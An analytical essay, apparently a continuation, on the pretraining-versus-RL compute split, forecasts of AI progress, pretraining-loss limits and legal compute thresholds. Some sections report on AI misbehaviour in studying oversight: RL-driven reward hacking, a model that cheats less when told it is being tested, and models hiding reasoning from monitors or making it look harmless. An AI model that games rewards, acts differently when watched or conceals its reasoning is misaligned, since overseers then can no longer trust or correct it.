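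What counts as pretraining or RL can change. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a developer under pressure to limit pretraining could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Methods that use RL to predict ordinary text already fall between the two categories. Developers may therefore do better to budget for the whole cycle, in which RL produces data, the data improve the next base model, and the better base model gets more from RL. No public experiment has yet measured the return on such a cycle at fixed total compute.

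### Effects on alignment and oversight

The two stages can affect a model's alignment as well as its capability. Anthropic post-trained four models as one batch, then ran automated audits that score misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. 机器之心 reports the results in order of increasing base-model strength: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training.

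Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan connects some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. By this reasoning, a developer that does less pretraining and compensates with more RL could get an equally capable model that behaves worse.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Better pretraining also makes oversight harder if, as draganover argues, lower loss lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, because people who monitor that reasoning will see less of what the model is doing. Kaplan accepts the concern but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, and considers unlimited RL on a capped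 base model the greater danger.

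## What does this imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters care about how developers divide compute because RL started as a very small part of the total. While its share was small, developers could multiply RL compute many times without using much more compute overall. Once RL takes a large share, multiplying it again requires a much larger total. If fast growth in RL compute caused much of the progress since 2024, progress could slow when that growth ends.

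### How much room does RL have to grow?

Suppose a developer keeps pretraining the same and multiplies its RL compute by g. If RL's share of the budget was s to begin with, the total budget grows by a factor of

1 + s(g − 1).

| Growth in RL | Growth in total budget, from a 1% share | Growth in total budget, from a 50% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.09 times | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 1.99 times | 50.5 times |
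| 1,000 times | 11 times | 500 times |

Using ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the budget if RL starts at a 1% share, but multiplies the budget by 5.5 if it starts at 50%. A developer with a fixed budget could still expand RL by taking compute from pretraining. RL could then grow 50-fold from a 1% share before it reached half of the total, but from a 50% share it could at most double, and only if the developer stopped pretraining.

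Josh You of Epoch AI based a forecast on this limit in May 2025, soon after OpenAI reported using ten times more RL compute for o3. He predicted that RL compute could keep growing at about that pace for roughly another year, then slow in 2026 to the growth rate of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew RL's starting share of compute, but a tenfold error in that share would move the date when RL reaches half of the total by only about five months. Suppose RL compute grows tenfold every four months, which was the time between the releases of o1 and o3, while total compute grows fourfold a year. RL then takes about eight and a half months to reach half of the total if it starts at 1%, and about thirteen and a half months if it starts at 0.1%.

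### Ord's estimate of what RL buys

Toby Ord was more pessimistic in a second essay, from October 2025, on how well RL scales. In the first, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he had argued that RL gives a model very little information per hour of training. In the second, he looked at results, mainly two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed the model's score on AIME problems rising with more RL, and the other showed it rising with longer thinking time.

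OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both were logarithmic, and Ord estimated that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, longer thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it about half as much, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart of o1 and o3 fitted this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

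To match the effect of a given increase in thinking, RL has to grow by roughly the square of that increase. Ord also used earlier estimates that 100 times as much pretraining has about the same effect as 1,000 times as much thinking.

| Improvement to match | Growth in RL compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking for 3 times as long | About 10 times |
| Thinking for 100 times as long | 10,000 times |
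| 100 times as much pretraining | 1,000,000 times |

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining as the one before, so going from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a millionfold increase. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL would improve a model only as much as one of those three steps.

Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9%, and improves the model as much as letting it think for three times as long, which would triple the compute needed for every answer. Ord therefore did not conclude that RL had been a bad investment. But Ord thought that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Since growth in pretraining also seemed to have stalled, Ord expected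 longer thinking to be the main remaining way to improve models with more compute, and expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive.

### Objections to the forecasts

Ord's millionfold estimate is very uncertain. It combines readings from charts with few numbers, mostly on one mathematics competition, with separate estimates about pretraining and thinking time. By Ord's figures, RL has to grow by the cube of the increase in pretraining to match it. If it only had to grow by the square, matching 100 times as much pretraining would take 10,000 times as much RL, rather than a million times as much.

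The charts also show RL on base models from 2024. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. If that holds for language models, the line would be steeper for RL on a better base model, and a developer who improved both stages would do better than Ord's table suggests.

Competition mathematics may also be an unfavourable test of RL, because pretraining text covers it in detail. Much less text explains how to work through a long software task with a particular set of tools. A developer might sensibly use most of its compute for RL to teach such skills, even if pretraining were the more efficient way to teach everything that both stages can teach.

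Neither forecast includes improvements in the training method. Khatri and colleagues, for example, raised the estimated ceiling of an RL run by doing one set of calculations at higher numerical precision. A series of similar improvements could keep RL advancing after its compute stops growing quickly. A developer can also increase the total budget for a final training run by moving chips from experiments or from serving customers, but it can only do this a limited number of times.

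Even if Ord was right about RL, the forecast of a lasting slowdown depended heavily on pretraining. Progress would stall only if pretraining stalled too. Otherwise, once RL's rapid growth ended, progress would return to roughly the pace that pretraining can sustain.

### What happened in 2026

The forecast about RL's share seems to have been roughly right. Post-training took more than half of the compute behind Cursor's early 2026 model, and one estimate gives a similar share for OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures measure different things and include more than RL, but they suggest that some developers could no longer scale RL a hundredfold without greatly increasing their total compute.

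Gains may also have shrunk during 2025. On Epoch AI's own version of its capability index, OpenAI's best models improved by 4.5 points from o1 to o3, by 3.2 from o3 to GPT-5, and by 2.0 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Each step took about four months. One would expect this if each further increase in RL was harder to afford or brought a smaller gain. But the margins of error on the individual scores are several points wide, and OpenAI changed more than RL between those models.

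Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the rate of progress had changed on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted the next six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, the length of software task that models can complete, and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

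This shows that the move to reasoning models brought a faster rate of progress as well as a single jump, which counts against the idea that RL gave only a one-off boost. It is a weaker test of the two forecasts, because they were about what would happen once RL could no longer grow faster than the budget, and most of Epoch AI's data came from before then. Several accelerating curves also fitted the data almost as well, so we can't get a precise growth rate from the study.

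Later results are more informative and show no general slowdown. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude models improved by about 16 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's models also kept improving, though more slowly than during the switch to reasoning models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress in the abilities most useful for AI research was fast and increasingly hard to measure.

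Ord's forecast failed partly because pretraining recovered, as Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's losses, and partly because methods improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so much that training compute predicts a model's ability much less well than pretraining loss does. A forecast based on how quickly compute can grow would miss most of these gains.

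None of this refutes Ord's estimate of the returns to RL itself. No developer has published a chart of scores against RL compute for its 2026 models, so the returns could be as poor as Ord thought, and better pretraining and methods could be making up for them.

### Three views of RL, three forecasts

Future AI progress depends on whether RL mainly amplifies existing abilities, combines basic skills, or teaches new ones. Forecasts based on these three possibilities differ most for tasks whose results are hard to check.

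| What RL mainly does | Progress once RL cannot outgrow the budget | Tasks that are hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifies | Depends on better base models | Improve about as fast as base models do |
| Combines skills | Continues as models learn new skills that RL can combine | Improve if developers can train their parts on checkable tasks |
| Acquires abilities | Continues as long as developers can supply new tasks and checkers | Fall further behind, unless developers can build reliable judges |

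If RL mainly amplifies skills the base model already has, forecasters should watch pretraining, because gains from RL would level off until a better base model arrived. The shrinking gains of 2025 and the strong results of 2026 fit this pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that every method of improvement was contributing and pretraining happened to recover.

The combination view predicts uneven progress on tasks that are hard to check. In a legal brief, for example, a program can check whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation is accurate, so RL can train those parts. But a program can't reliably judge whether the argument would persuade a court. A model that learned to find sources, check its claims and revise its drafts would write better briefs, but its judgement about which argument to make might improve much more slowly. The experiments on combining skills suggest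 that this kind of transfer is possible but often fails when the training tasks contain only the separate parts.

If RL can give models new abilities, progress could be very fast on tasks that have a checker, and the gap between those tasks and others would be widest. Developers would then have a strong incentive to make more kinds of work checkable, so forecasters would need to consider the supply and price of good tasks and the risk of reward hacking, as well as chips.

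Epoch AI's measures of acceleration cover mostly mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Its fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

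WeirdML does not settle how RL affects hard-to-check tasks, because a program scores its results too. It is better evidence about whether gains from RL transfer to other tasks, since developers have not focused their RL on working under WeirdML's restrictions. That evidence is still limited, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. A good test would track models' performance on work that experts have to grade, such as legal or historical analysis, over a period when RL improved and pretraining did not.

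### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

Proposals to slow AI development face the same uncertainty. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support one such proposal, in which developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Loss has some advantages for this purpose, since it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach 100% as benchmark scores do, and can be measured before RL begins.

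The proposal makes most sense if RL mainly amplifies abilities the base model already has, because a limit on the base model would then also limit what RL could produce. If RL can add new abilities, developers could keep making models more capable without crossing the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not capture progress outside pretraining, that losses are hard to compare between developers, that they do not correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

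Kaplan agrees that developers must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers could also make their losses look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make a capability score look worse, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

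Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to decide whether a developer that changed its tokenizer or training objective was cheating or trying a different method.

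They also expect that under a limit on loss, researchers would continue to find better pretraining methods that developers couldn't use. If someone stole those methods, or a developer abandoned the agreement, capabilities could rise suddenly. RL also might not need better base models. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training could turn existing ones into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

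They still support the proposal, because it would slow at least part of AI development and developers could add other limits later. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that loss misses at least half the picture but is worth tracking. These are good answers to the complaint that a loss limit is incomplete, but they don't address Kaplan's main objection that the limit could make AI development more dangerous.

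### Would heavier RL be more dangerous?

Kaplan expects that if developers could not improve their base models, they would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper ones. Kaplan fears this would produce worse behaviour, and cites the audits of four Claude models, in which those with stronger base models scored better on alignment.

One reason for caution is that the best score came from Fable 5.2, which may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task is a different kind of test from Anthropic's audit. The result still makes Fable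 5.2's audit score harder to interpret, but most of the improvement remains when only the other three models are counted.

A larger problem is that the comparison does not test what Kaplan fears. The four models had different base models but went through the same round of post-training, whereas developers under a limit on loss would combine weaker base models with more RL. A direct test would compare two equally capable models, one with a strong base and little RL, the other with a weaker base and much more RL. No developer has published such a comparison.

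Stronger base models pose a separate danger because they can do more without writing out their reasoning for people to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. A limit on loss might slow this trend, which is probably the best safety argument for such a limit.

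Kaplan's reply that monitoring models will also improve is only partly convincing. A better monitor will notice more in what it can see, but it can't read reasoning that the other model never wrote down. It would have to rely on that model's actions, or on methods for examining its internal activity. Heavy RL could also hide misbehaviour if a model earned more reward by making its reasoning look harmless. The published evidence is too thin to say which danger is greater.

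A broader set of limits would depend less on the answer. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants developers to track a capability score measured after training, a model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check these figures on unreleased models. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the compute a company uses to improve capabilities in any way. Such a limit would give developers no reason to move work from pretraining into RL. It would require a workable way to distinguish research that improves capabilities from research on safety or products. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding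 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would make such a limit easier to check.

The first voluntary step was nevertheless a delay to pretraining. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

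### What happens to compute thresholds?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute to identify frontier models. Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, often much less, which suggests that the threshold now misses some highly capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL and other post-training.

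In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, are exceptions and did exceed the threshold. Nesov also estimates that, with methods that became available in 2026, developers need about a third of the compute to reach the same capability, so a model that used to need 3 × 10^26 FLOPs would now need 10^26. If so, the law could fail to cover a model as capable as one it covered a year earlier. Kaplan expects that a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in one training run.

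RL makes a legal threshold on training FLOPs less reliable, even when the law counts RL compute, as California's does. At Olmo 3's ratio of GPU-hours to FLOPs, a developer could use as much machine time for RL as for pretraining and add only about 5% to its FLOP count. A large increase in RL could therefore change a model's abilities without bringing it noticeably closer to the threshold. Letting the finished model think for longer adds nothing to its training compute.

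International agreements could have a similar problem, because many proposals assume that inspectors can find dangerous projects by monitoring the largest computing clusters. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. The compute that RL requires is a partial safeguard, because a secret project that ran its own RL would still need many chips for a long time. It would need far fewer chips if it could train on the outputs of a model that had already been through RL.

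Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. That would still be about ten times the compute used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model, so it would spare most academic and non-profit projects. But if efficiency improved threefold every year, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOPs to train would fall below the new threshold in only about two years.
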